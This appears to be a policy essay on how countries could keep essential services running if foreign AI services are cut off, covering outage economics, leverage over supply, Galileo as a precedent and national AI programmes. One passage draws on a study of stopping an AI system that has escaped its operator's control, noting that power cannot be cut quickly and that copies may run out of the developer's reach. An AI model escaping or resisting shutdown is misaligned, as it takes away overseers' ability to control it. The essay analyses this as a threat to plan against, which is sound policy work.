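The disease-control agency coped well when the fire stopped the national system for reporting infectious diseases. It took urgent reports by telephone, and within a day local health centres were entering other cases in an online form from Naver, a Korean internet company. Hospitals sent weekly figures through Google Forms, which runs on a foreign company's cloud. The temporary method was good enough to follow outbreaks. The health centres' forms recorded 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the official records that the agency completed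 later.

After the fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon, state auditors blamed illegal electrical work by an unregistered contractor, a weak first response, and poor backup and recovery arrangements (김, 2026, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*). None of these causes involved foreign suppliers. The government now plans recovery arrangements for 97 key systems by 2028 and will close the Daejeon centre in 2030 (한, 2026, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*). The most important systems should then be restored within an hour of a disaster (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). Parliament has approved 343 billion won for the recovery systems and the move. In most countries, the main objection to a second site will be its cost.

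### What a site at home protects against

| Event | Does a data centre at home help? | What else the institution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut undersea cables | Yes, if the whole service runs inside the country | A test with foreign links disconnected, in case the login system is abroad |
| War or disaster in another country | Yes | Its own copy of any data held there |
| War, flood or blackout at home | No | A second site outside the affected area |
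| Fire in the building | No | Machines already running elsewhere, as well as backups |
| Software fault | Only if the site runs different software | A simpler program or trained staff |
| Foreign government's order | Only if the country also controls the service | Its own hardware, weights and engineers |

Amazon's data centres were located in the Gulf but controlled by a US company, so a US government order could have shut them down, as the drones did. Using local data centres gave the banks faster connections and local legal protection for their data, but little resilience to either a physical attack or a foreign order.

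A small country such as Bahrain has no room for two sites far enough apart that one war could not damage both. A distant backup has to be abroad, perhaps under an agreement with an ally, and another government then has power over it. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. Those should survive a drone strike, but a battery fire or a faulty update could still shut them down.

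## Why would a government pay for backup instead of leaving it to operators?

The best reason for a government to pay for backup is that operators bear only part of the harm from an outage, so they tend to buy too little protection. The case is stronger because operators that share a supplier fail together, dependence gives a foreign government leverage, and an unsafe model is easier to withdraw when the institutions using it have a fallback. None of these arguments proves that the backup has to be a national data centre. The right amount to spend also depends on how likely an interruption is and how much it would cost, and nobody has measured either well.

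### Operators bear only part of the harm

When a power company can't supply a factory, the company loses the sale, but the factory may lose a day's output. Economists call the factory's loss an external cost because it does not appear in the power company's accounts. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on backup to protect its customers.

In an invented example, a reserve of computers and staff costs $60 million a year. An interruption to the usual AI service lasts 14 days and costs the country $50 million a day, or $700 million. The reserve is less capable than the usual service, so it avoids only half the loss, or $350 million. It is worth buying if the yearly chance of an interruption is more than 60/350, or about 17 per cent, which is roughly one interruption every six years.

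An operator that bears a fifth of the loss saves only $70 million by having the reserve, so the yearly chance of that loss would have to be at least 60/70, or about 86 per cent, to justify the purchase. If the chance is between 17 and 86 per cent, the reserve is a good investment for the country but a bad one for the operator.

| Interruption | Loss the reserve avoids | Yearly chance that justifies it for the country | For an operator bearing a fifth of the loss |
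|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days at $50 million a day | $350 million | 17% | 86% |
| 3 days at $50 million a day | $75 million | 80% | Not worth it even if certain |
| 14 days at $10 million a day | $70 million | 86% | Not worth it even if certain |
| 60 days at $50 million a day | $1.5 billion | 4% | 20% |

Most institutions are probably closest to the $10 million a day row now. If a central bank loses its drafting assistant, or a grid operator has to review repair requests by hand, the harm is small, and an expensive reserve is hard to justify even for the country as a whole. The case for a reserve gets stronger as AI takes over work that people can no longer do without it.

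The probability is the hardest number to estimate. In the four years since ChatGPT's release, one government order has led a developer to withdraw leading models worldwide. That suggests a probability of 25 per cent a year, but one event is very weak evidence. If such orders come at random, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than one order a century to more than one a year, which covers every percentage in the table.

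London Economics' *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2021) estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost the UK £1.42 billion over 24 hours and £7.64 billion over seven days. The seven-day cost is less than seven times the one-day cost, presumably because people find other ways to work. Satellite navigation's yearly benefit was £13.62 billion, or about £37 million a day, so suddenly losing it for a day would cost roughly 38 times its average daily benefit. Estimates of how much AI raises productivity may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of losing it suddenly.

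The British government announced £155 million for a backup, and the case for it included the £1.4 billion cost of a one-day outage, according to GPS World's *UK announces £155M investment in Timing Centre, eLoran, GNSS warning system*. Of the £155 million, £71 million will begin a national programme for eLoran, a navigation system that uses ground-based radio transmitters, according to Spatial Source's *UK commits £155 million for PNT resilience*. If the £155 million halved the cost of one seven-day outage, a 4 per cent chance of such an outage over the life of the equipment would justify the spending. The real threshold is higher because the money only starts the eLoran programme.

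American officials left more of the problem to users. In *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*, Mason, Bonomo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, compared possible backups for GPS, the American satellite navigation system, with the cost of realistic disruptions. They doubted claims that losing GPS would cause severe economic loss, according to Breaking Defense's *USG Should Beware Exaggerated GPS Threats* (2021). The Department of Homeland Security, which commissioned the study, recommended in its *Report on Positioning, Navigation* that individual users be responsible for coping with temporary outages. Users can keep local backups or delay their work until the signal returns.

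Yet the RAND study also found that federal investment in a network that distributes accurate time was likely to be worthwhile, according to GPS World's *RAND*. The two conclusions are compatible because a ship can wait an hour for its position, while telephone networks and many other systems need the same accurate time and can share one source of it. A similar division could work for AI. Operators would handle short interruptions themselves, and the government would consider paying for backup against long ones that affect many operators at once.

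A good objection is that external harm may justify regulation without justifying public spending, since a government could require each operator to keep a fallback. The cheapest fallback may also prevent most of the loss that a more expensive one would. Suppose that keeping older software and practising with it costs $10 million a year and avoids $250 million of the $700 million loss. This is worthwhile if the annual chance of an interruption is above 4 per cent. Replacing it with the $60 million reserve costs another $50 million a year and avoids another $100 million, so the upgrade is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50 per cent.

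Regulation works less well where an operator cannot keep its own adequate fallback. A small water company may be unable to hire people who can run a large model, and some tasks may have no simpler method that still works. A government could reasonably pay for a shared reserve in those cases, but most operators that use AI are not in this position.

### Operators that share a supplier fail together

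Ten operators can each have a sensible backup plan that fails when all ten need it at once. Suppose each would need 100 accelerators in an emergency, and cloud companies have 400 to spare. Each operator tests its plan in a different month, finds 100 accelerators and passes. Then their common supplier stops its service, and they need 1,000 accelerators on the same afternoon. They also have to compete for the 400 with every ordinary company that used the same supplier.

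In March 2026, customers moving out of the damaged part of Amazon's UAE cloud region rushed to the rest of the region, which made it slower to start ordinary computing machines there. No one has documented a similar rush for AI capacity. In June 2026, most of Anthropic's customers could go back to its older models, which ran on computers the company already had.

Sharing a reserve normally saves money because operators rarely need it at the same time. If each of the ten operators had an independent 5 per cent chance of needing the reserve in a given month, 300 accelerators would be enough 99.9 per cent of the time. If they all depended on one supplier, there would be a 5 per cent chance that they needed all 1,000. A common supplier therefore removes most of the saving from sharing.

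The reserve can still be affordable if it covers only essential work. If a fifth of each operator's use is essential, 200 accelerators are enough. Someone has to decide in advance which work is essential, and operators have little reason to put their own work last. Otherwise, spare capacity goes to whoever pays most, and a bank's marketing department might outbid a water company.

Roy Ka-Wei Lee argues in The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026) that Singapore should treat open and regional models as "strategic public goods" that can serve as fallback capacity. The term fits the models, since any number of hospitals can download the same weights, but not the computers that run them, since an accelerator in use at one hospital is unavailable to others. A government that pays for an open model has therefore provided only part of the backup, because hospitals also need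 computers to run it.

Operators could reserve spare capacity by contract before an emergency, and a government could pass a law that puts critical institutions first in the queue. Both cost taxpayers little. But a reservation helps only if the emergency doesn't also stop the supplier, and a priority law binds only companies under the government's authority. A compromise would be to copy electricity grid operators, which buy spare generation for everyone and recover the cost from users. A government could organise an AI reserve, charge the institutions that the reserve protects, and pay only for those that can't afford the charge.

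### Dependence as leverage

A country that can't run essential services without a foreign supplier may have to make concessions to that supplier's government, even if the service never stops. *Weaponised Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary commerce creates this kind of power. Businesses look for efficient, well-connected services, so they come to rely on a few hubs. SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments, became a hub because a network is more useful to each bank when more banks use it.

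A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to collect information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it also needs laws and agencies that can make the companies running the hub cooperate. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could cut countries off from financial messaging, but that the United States lacked the institutions to do the same with the internet.

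The June 2026 directive showed that the United States can now cut off AI services. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares this power to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. A remote AI service might also enable surveillance (a "panopticon effect"), because the questions a central bank's staff ask a model can show what the bank is worried about.

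A bank can change its AI model on its own, whereas it gains little by leaving SWIFT unless other banks leave too. Leading models come from few companies largely because training is so expensive, not because customers all need the same model. Farrell and Newman point out that oil markets are hard to use as a weapon because they have no single point of control. AI could become similarly hard to use as a weapon if developers in several countries offered models good enough for essential work.

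*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, or hegemon, that threatens to withhold an input unless a foreign firm or government makes a concession. The target accepts if the concession would harm it less than losing the input. If a country's critical services are worth 100 with a foreign AI service and 60 without it, the supplier's government can extract concessions worth up to 40. A backup that raises the value without the foreign service to 85 reduces that maximum to 15. The backup is therefore useful even in years without an interruption, and the calculation of the $60 million reserve leaves out that benefit.

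There is little evidence yet of such bargaining over AI services. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership, but it did so to gain new technology, not in response to a threatened cutoff. The June directive also contained no demands on foreign governments.

Clayton and colleagues find that a small alternative can remove a large share of the hegemon's power. A simplified version of their formula shows why. If a supplier with a share *s* of the spending on an input withdraws, the input's cost is multiplied by (1 − *s*) to the power −1/(ε − 1), where ε measures how easily buyers can substitute one source for another. If ε is 5, losing a supplier with 95 per cent of the market raises the cost by 111 per cent, while losing one with 85 per cent raises it by 61 per cent. A ten-point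 fall matters much less when the supplier's share is smaller. Going from 50 to 40 per cent reduces the increase only from 19 to 14 per cent.

The value of 5 is only for illustration, but the pattern matters for a country with a limited budget. Such a country may not need to replace its foreign AI service, because a modest backup that keeps payments and electricity running could remove much of the foreign government's leverage, provided that government cannot switch off the backup too.

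Clayton and colleagues also warn that countries can leave each other worse off by protecting themselves. In their model, a global service becomes more productive as more countries use it. A country that switches to a domestic alternative makes the global service slightly worse for everyone else, but has no reason to take that harm into account. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely, and all of them end up worse off than if there were neither coercion nor protection against it. The hegemon loses too, so it can gain by accepting rules that limit its own threats.

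This warning applies mainly to countries that ban foreign AI or train expensive national models to replace it. If twenty countries do that, they pay for much the same work twenty times, and the leading developers have fewer customers to share their costs. A reserve that runs an existing open-weight model only in emergencies does much less damage, because the country keeps buying the foreign service the rest of the time.

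A more practical objection is that backup may only move the dependence elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which found that about 70 per cent had a foreign partner, usually an American one. National data centres built to escape American clouds mostly replaced one kind of dependence on America with another. This is a serious weakness in many "sovereign" projects, but a ban on new chips would leave the dependent country months or years to respond, instead of the hours it would have if it lost cloud access. Such a ban would still be leverage, but less useful for forcing a quick concession.

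### What Galileo cost and what it bought

Europe faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. In the 1990s much of the world relied on GPS, which the US military controlled. The United States deliberately limited the civilian signal's accuracy to roughly 100 metres. It stopped in May 2000 and decided in 2007 to buy new satellites without the ability to degrade the signal this way, according to the US government's *Selective Availability*.

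European transport ministers approved Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, in March 2002, almost two years after the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal. The European Space Agency's (ESA) *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives European independence as the chief reason. ESA also notes that the military operators of GPS and GLONASS, the Russian system, did not guarantee uninterrupted service. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that American assurances could never be fully credible, even to allies, and expect the same problem with AI.

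Galileo also shows how badly governments can underestimate the cost of independence. Hein's *Inside Galileo* gives early estimates of €1.1 billion for development and about €3.2 billion to deploy all the satellites, but the initial constellation eventually cost around €10 billion. Hein, who spent more than two decades on the project, says some of the economic arguments for it were "misconceived or greatly exaggerated", but he considers breaking the GPS monopoly and keeping Europe competitive in an important technology to be sound motives. After the EU had spent about €18 billion on Galileo and its Earth-observation programme, Copernicus, EU auditors complained that it had done too little to encourage people to use them, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*.

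Galileo gave users better coverage as well as insurance, because a receiver can combine its signals with those from GPS. This helps in cities and in northern Europe. An American colleague told Hein that Galileo was "the best investment in GPS", because GPS improved quickly after a period of stagnation. Duplication was therefore less wasteful than the model of Clayton and colleagues might imply. Duplication in AI could bring a similar benefit if institutions build software that can switch between models.

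Galileo is a weaker precedent for AI, which changes faster. Its first services came more than 14 years after approval. Navigation satellites remain useful for a decade or more, but a newer AI model can overtake an older one within months. The British eLoran programme is probably a better guide. It uses a different, simpler technology to keep essential users working and does not try to match everything satellites can do.

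### Making it easier to withdraw an unsafe model

Backup might also help a government or developer withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. This is an inference from the damage outages cause, not an established finding. Officials have a strong reason to wait for more evidence before stopping a model that hospitals and power companies can't work without, but waiting is harder to justify if those institutions have a fallback.

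Suppose a dangerous fault would cause $5 billion of harm if officials left the model running, and withdrawing the model would cost $700 million. Withdrawal makes sense if the chance of such a fault is above 14 per cent. If backup cuts the cost of withdrawal to $350 million, the threshold falls to 7 per cent. Officials could then act earlier, on weaker evidence. They would also withdraw harmless models more often, which is an additional cost.

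A backup's effect depends on who decides whether a suspect model should stay in use. A backup in Japan makes little difference to an American official who ignores losses there. It matters more to a Japanese regulator that wants local banks to stop using the model, because the regulator has to answer for the disruption.

Backup would not remove the legal and practical obstacles to a shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how the United States could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the system's electricity fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. A data centre might also keep running on its own generators, as happened in two recent events. A developer also can't shut a model down if copies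 are running on computers the developer doesn't control.

Open-weight models make that last problem worse. Nobody can recall weights after people have downloaded them, and users with enough skill can remove a model's safeguards. Storing weights that are already public gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But if a government fills its reserve with an open-weight model and someone finds a dangerous fault in it, the developer cannot fix every copy remotely. The government can still switch off its own machines, though the institutions then need another fallback without the same fault.

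For this purpose, trained people and older software are safer than a second AI model. They let an institution stop using AI altogether for a while, and their faults are likely to differ from those of the AI they replace. The safety argument therefore supports keeping some fallback, but only weakly supports buying accelerators.

### Would public backup be wasted?

A permanent reserve could be worth building even though the June 2026 interruption lasted less than three weeks and no essential service is known to have failed. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse powers they have successfully used once. They also report a warning from the French president that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

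Nobody knew on 12 June when the models would return, so the interruption's short duration offers only limited reassurance. A country can't order, install and test a reserve in three weeks, so it has to decide before it knows whether the next interruption will be long. The sceptic is right about the present scale of the harm, though. The June interruption is a good reason to prepare for deeper dependence, but not to buy a large reserve at once.

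Another objection is that software spreads despite export controls. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, but academic papers and open-source software spread it anyway, and the government had largely abandoned the controls by 2000. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that American AI is advanced but not unique, and that badly applied controls encourage foreign competitors. He adds that no country can suddenly ban the use of open-source AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicts that restrictions will work only briefly, and cites an estimate that open models were six to nine months behind the best closed ones. By December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the gap at about three months.

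Woodward and Rogoyski answer that controls which eventually fail can still do harm for months or years. This argument is most convincing for cyber defence, where being a few months behind an attacker can be damaging, and less so for scheduling power plants, where last year's model may be adequate. The spread of open models strengthens the case for a modest reserve because it makes the model itself cheap, leaving mainly the computers and staff to pay for.

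The hardest objection to answer is that public backup may make operators careless, which economists call moral hazard. Take the fallback that costs $10 million a year and avoids $250 million of losses in an interruption. An operator bearing a fifth of the harm would save $50 million, so it would pay for the fallback if the yearly chance of an interruption were above 20 per cent. Suppose a public reserve already avoids most of that harm, and the operator's own fallback avoids only another $50 million. The operator's share of the saving is then $10 million, so it would keep the fallback only if an interruption were certain every year. If it drops the fallback and the public reserve fails, it has no backup.

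Central banks have a similar problem when they lend to banks in trouble, and they reduce it by asking for good collateral and often charging above normal market rates. A government could set comparable terms for an AI reserve. It could admit only operators that had recently completed a working day without their usual AI service, limit them to essential tasks, and charge them every year whether they used the reserve or not.

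## Which parts of an AI service need to be under national control?

To keep essential services running after a foreign cutoff, a country needs to control the parts of the AI system whose loss would stop those services at once. These are the machines that run the model, a stored copy of its weights, the software through which people use it, and enough local staff to repair the system. Chips can come from abroad, because those already installed keep working after a ban. Almost no country needs to train a leading model to have a backup, though there are other arguments for training one in Europe.

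### How soon a refusal would stop the service

If a foreign government bans its companies from supplying a country's AI services, the effect depends on what the country was buying from them. The times below are rough estimates based on how each layer works, and assume the other layers keep working.

| What the foreign supplier refuses | When the service stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a closed model | At once | The customer has no copy |
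| A cloud or data centre that the supplier runs, even on national soil | As soon as the supplier obeys | The supplier controls the machines |
| Software licences | At the next licence check or renewal, from days to a year or more | Some programs stop without a valid licence |
| Repairs by the supplier's engineers | At the first serious fault that local staff cannot fix | Nobody else knows the system |
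| Spare parts | After months or years | Breakdowns gradually use up the stock |
| New accelerators | At the next expansion or upgrade | Installed chips keep working |
| New versions of an open-weight model | Never, for the stored version | The customer has the weights |

If a central bank downloads a model's weights in 2026, the model will summarise a document just as well in 2030. But it will have no information about laws passed or software flaws discovered after its training, and the bank will also have to keep the older software that runs it.

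The availability of new open-weight models is less certain. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limiting access to Chinese ones. An association of smaller technology companies asked the government to distinguish between a model that a foreign adversary operates and public weights that a company runs on its own machines. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement supporting open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying in the other direction. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that planners should assume that policy can change the availability of any particular open model.

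Accelerators wear out. Suppose a bank needs 64 of them to run its model, owns 80, and loses 6 per cent of the working ones each year. Without replacements, it would have enough for a little over three and a half years. If it had started with only 64, it would probably fall short within about three months. The failure rate is invented, but the example shows that spares can give a country years to find another supplier or move to smaller models.

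Making the chips domestically is much harder. Meinhardt and colleagues describe attempts by SiPearl in France, which designs processors, and Rapidus in Japan, which aims to manufacture advanced chips. Even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so a country that insisted on controlling chip production would wait a very long time for backup capacity.

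### How equipment on national soil can still stop

An institution that owns its servers usually rents some of the software on them. Some programs periodically check their licence with the vendor, and shut down or lose functions if they get no reply. Others keep running but stop receiving security updates. The institution can tolerate this for a while, but newly discovered flaws go unfixed, and it may eventually have to disconnect the system from its other networks.

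Suppliers also often keep remote access to install updates and fix faults, and the same access may let them lock accounts or switch machines off. Login systems are easy to overlook. If a power company's staff sign in through an American cloud company's identity service, losing that service could lock them out of a local AI tool that otherwise works normally.

The laws of a supplier's home country can apply to the equipment through the parent company. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes other countries' concern about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities make US-headquartered companies hand over data. The act covers only access to data, but a government can also order a parent company to stop its foreign subsidiary from supplying a customer. American export rules can also apply to American chips and software after a foreign company has bought them. The June 2026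 directive, for example, covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

The large American cloud companies offer three kinds of "sovereign" cloud, which would behave differently after such an order:

- **The American company runs the cloud with extra controls.** The controls protect the customer's data, but the company can still suspend the service.
- **A local company runs it.** S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a venture of two other French companies, uses Microsoft's. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, these arrangements aim to block foreign demands for data. They should also help with continuity, because French staff operate the machines, but Google or Microsoft might have to stop sending updates.
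- **The cloud runs on the customer's premises, disconnected from the supplier's network.** This gives the best protection against a remote shutdown, although there are doubts about how completely some of these systems are disconnected.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two. It is separate from Amazon's global network and only EU residents operate it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. If the US government ordered Amazon to close it, the German managers might have to choose between their owner's instructions and European law, and it is unclear which they would follow.

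### Training or inference?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue for controlling inference and leaving frontier training to others, largely because of cost. They cite estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and faster since 2020. At the lower rate, a budget that paid for one complete run in 2027 would pay for about 7 per cent of one in 2030. Growth may slow as power, capital and data run short, but a state would still have to keep increasing its spending to keep up. It would also need experienced researchers, and it could not get that experience through spending alone.

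Matching an older model gets cheaper just as steadily. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million in 2026. A determined state can always build something like last year's model, though it can often download one for free. Woodward and Rogoyski call such trailing capability "a floor, not parity", and worry most about relying on it for cyber defence.

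The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, had reached a similar view five months before the June directive. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to concentrate on domestic inference for services such as health care, border management and national security. It argues that people often overstate how much domestic computing a country needs, and that refusing the best foreign models would itself weaken a country.

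A country can also train its own model without trying to match the frontier. A group led by the South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters. The main training run took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia accelerators, or at most 2.7 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost at most about $8 million, not counting staff, data, failed experiments and later training. A medium-sized country can afford this, and it gains engineers who know how to train and adapt a large model.

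The strongest argument for going further is in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own*, by Cyron and Jitsev of Germany's Helmholtz research centres. They point out that developers decide with every new release whether to publish the weights, and that politicians can stop them from publishing. They see no evidence that anyone can adapt an older open model to match the next generation. If Europe lost access to new models, its industry and research could fall steadily further behind.

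They give three more reasons. It is very hard to work out from the weights alone how training shaped a model's behaviour, so people who have built such models can better judge their risks. Builders also see new uses first and can keep them secret. And public researchers cannot properly study how leading models are made unless someone trains one openly.

The argument about access is persuasive over five or ten years, but it is a weak case for backup, because a European training programme would help in a cutoff only if it had already produced a usable model. Smaller open projects can meet part of the need to understand how models work. The Swiss developers of Apertus, for example, published their training data and methods as well as the weights. Cyron and Jitsev would probably answer, reasonably, that some risks appear only in the most capable models. They also work in the field that would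 receive much of the money.

The cost would be high even for the EU. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* put the need at about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, each containing two accelerators, on no more than five sites. Woodward and Rogoyski give a cost of $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, so the hardware would cost $12–20 billion. They also give a figure of about 550,000 accelerators for a single American site, Colossus 2, by mid-2026.

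The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 processors each, so at least four would have to work on the same model to reach the proposed scale. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's plans fall far short of what Europe needs. But a co-author of one "CERN for AI" proposal, commenting on the blog Silicon Continent, no longer supports a publicly funded attempt to compete directly with the leading laboratories. The commenter also distrusts strategies that rely on open models, because independent tests suggested that Chinese open models were falling further behind. Raschka's December estimate of a three-month gap makes the worry about open models less pressing.

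In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz suggests that the EU use smaller models wherever they are good enough and make the United States depend on Europe for something in return. The first suggestion is more useful for payments and electricity, because an institution can act on it without waiting for European industry to change.

### What the index of national programmes counts

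Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, a figure from the April 2026 edition of an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which CNAS updated in August, covers 184 projects. Each project must have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data.

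In the new edition, the share of infrastructure and model projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent. Of the remaining 63 per cent or so, four-fifths involve an American company, which is roughly half of all these projects. A project with no disclosed foreign partner may still use foreign technology. The entry for A.X K1, for example, lists only Korean partners, but its developers trained it on Nvidia chips.

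The index is also a poor guide to what would survive a cutoff, because it counts both supplying hardware and operating a service as partnerships. In France, a public computing centre in Montpellier hosts and operates Adastra2, an extension of a national supercomputer. Two American companies, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, supplied the hardware, and an order against them would leave the installed machine running. Oracle, also American, is listed as the operator of Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", which therefore depends on the company's daily cooperation, and an order against Oracle could stop the service.

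The index also does not weight projects by size, so a $4.2 million grant for computing at the University of Cape Town counts the same as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion cloud. The budget totals combine money already spent with contracts and announcements. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, but that total does not show how many machines are running. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many sovereign AI efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

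The evidence on models is more encouraging. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of model projects now train from scratch, partly because governments fear a cutoff. The index page lists 21 such projects out of about 63, which is closer to a third. Most of these models are small, but Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that 43 of 50 language-model projects in the index had released their weights in some form or announced that they would. Other countries can store public weights, so not every country has to train its own model.

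### Four national programmes after a cutoff

The table below compares what would probably happen if the United States stopped its companies from supplying each country. It assumes that local staff can keep the machines working without help from the manufacturers.

| Country | What would probably keep running | What would stop or be at risk |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Public research supercomputers, with open-weight models | Remote American models; later, expansion |
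| United Arab Emirates | Falcon and other open-weight models on Emirati-run machines | Remote American models; the Oracle-run cloud; later, expansion |
| Japan | The Fugaku supercomputer and smaller Japanese models | Remote American models; later, supplies of foreign accelerators |
| Switzerland | Apertus, on any suitable Swiss-run machine | Remote American models; later, supplies of foreign accelerators |

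**United Kingdom.** Britain's public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, mostly through Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. A group of British companies was using it to build an open-weight model for release in late 2026. However, Isambard-AI is a research machine, and a bank or grid operator could not move its work there on the day of a cutoff unless it already had an agreement, secure connections and tested software.

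More recent British spending is meant to build an industry. In June the government announced £1.1 billion for chips and a strategy to support British AI start-ups (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). In November its Sovereign AI fund invested in Fractile, a British company that designs AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). On 2 December the government named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). These investments may reduce dependence in the 2030s, but they would not keep a payment-screening tool running next month.

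**United Arab Emirates.** The UAE's programme has by far the most money behind it, with about $148 billion reportedly deployed at home and abroad since early 2024. The country has produced several open-weight models, including Falcon and Jais, and its state-backed company G42 runs its own cloud business, so it has a real chance of continuing without American operators. But Abu Dhabi's government expects the Oracle-run cloud, with more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators, to support its AI services. Moving those services to G42's machines quickly would be difficult unless engineers had prepared for it. The country's data centres are also within range of Iranian drones, which attacked Amazon's buildings there in March.

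**Japan.** Of these four governments, Japan's approach is closest to deliberate backup. Japan still uses American services, but Song and colleagues describe Fugaku and a set of Japanese open-weight models as a way to continue if access to foreign services fails. Fujitsu, a Japanese company, designed Fugaku's processors, so Japan depends less on an American company to maintain them. But Fugaku has no accelerators and is better suited to smaller models. Its planned successor, FugakuNEXT, will use Nvidia accelerators, which will make it much better at AI but also more dependent on an American supplier for parts.

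Swiss public institutions trained the language model Apertus from scratch on a supercomputer in Lugano. The Canton of Ticino then adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Llama Scout, one of Meta's open-weight models. The domestic model is good enough for this modest task, but that doesn't show that it could review a bank's software for flaws or plan a power grid's repairs.

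On this evidence, Switzerland has the clearest working example, and the UAE has the most capacity, though a large part of it is foreign-run. Japan has thought hardest about continuity. Britain has useful machines and growing expertise, but they are only weakly linked to critical institutions. These judgements could change quickly if any of the four published results from a real test in which a hospital or utility did a day's essential work with all American services disconnected.

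### "Sovereign AI" as a sales term

Critics accuse technology companies of "sovereignty washing", which means marketing products as sovereign when they leave the customer just as dependent. Nvidia's chief executive began telling governments in 2023 that every country needed sovereign AI, and the company reportedly now makes about $30 billion a year from such sales, or 14 per cent of its revenue. Song and colleagues call the wider business "sovereignty as a service" and say it can make buyers more dependent while appearing to give them independence.

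The American government also promotes American technology as a way to achieve sovereign AI. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that partners may set the rules for using a system while the chips, leading models and cloud it depends on stay under American control. Many governments want sovereign AI as protection against that control, according to Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*. Buyers and sellers can therefore sign the same contract with opposite ideas of its purpose.

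Meinhardt and colleagues agree that many of these products shift dependence instead of removing it. Their institute at Stanford has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so this criticism goes against its funders' interests. They also find benefits, such as keeping public records in the country and giving local developers their first access to accelerators. But a government that pays for local capacity may not keep it. OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK data-centre project in 2026 without any order from Washington. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, warns that British public spending can entrench the dependence it is supposed to reduce.

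A buyer who wants continuity should ask for a disconnection test before paying in full. The buyer closes every link to the supplier and to other countries, then restarts the whole system, because some programs check their licences only at startup. Local staff restore the model from a stored copy and replace an accelerator with one from local stock. The test should last longer than the interval between licence checks, since a weekend test could miss a monthly check.

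Documents can cover what the disconnection test misses. The licence should let the buyer keep using the installed version if the supplier withdraws. The buyer also needs a record of the supplier's ownership up to the final parent company, and a list of everyone with administrator access, showing who employs them and where. Bennett School (2025) recommends a contractual right to audit AI systems in public services, because officials otherwise need the vendor's consent to inspect them. An audit clause would let the buyer repeat the disconnection test after major updates, which can add foreign dependencies to a system that previously passed.

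A supplier that promises to fight a shutdown order in court will probably still obey it first, as Anthropic did in June. The buyer should therefore ask which machines would keep running during the court case and who would operate them. If the supplier cannot answer, or will not let the buyer test the answer, the buyer should plan as though the service could stop at once.

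## Could a domestic fallback do the work, and what would it cost?

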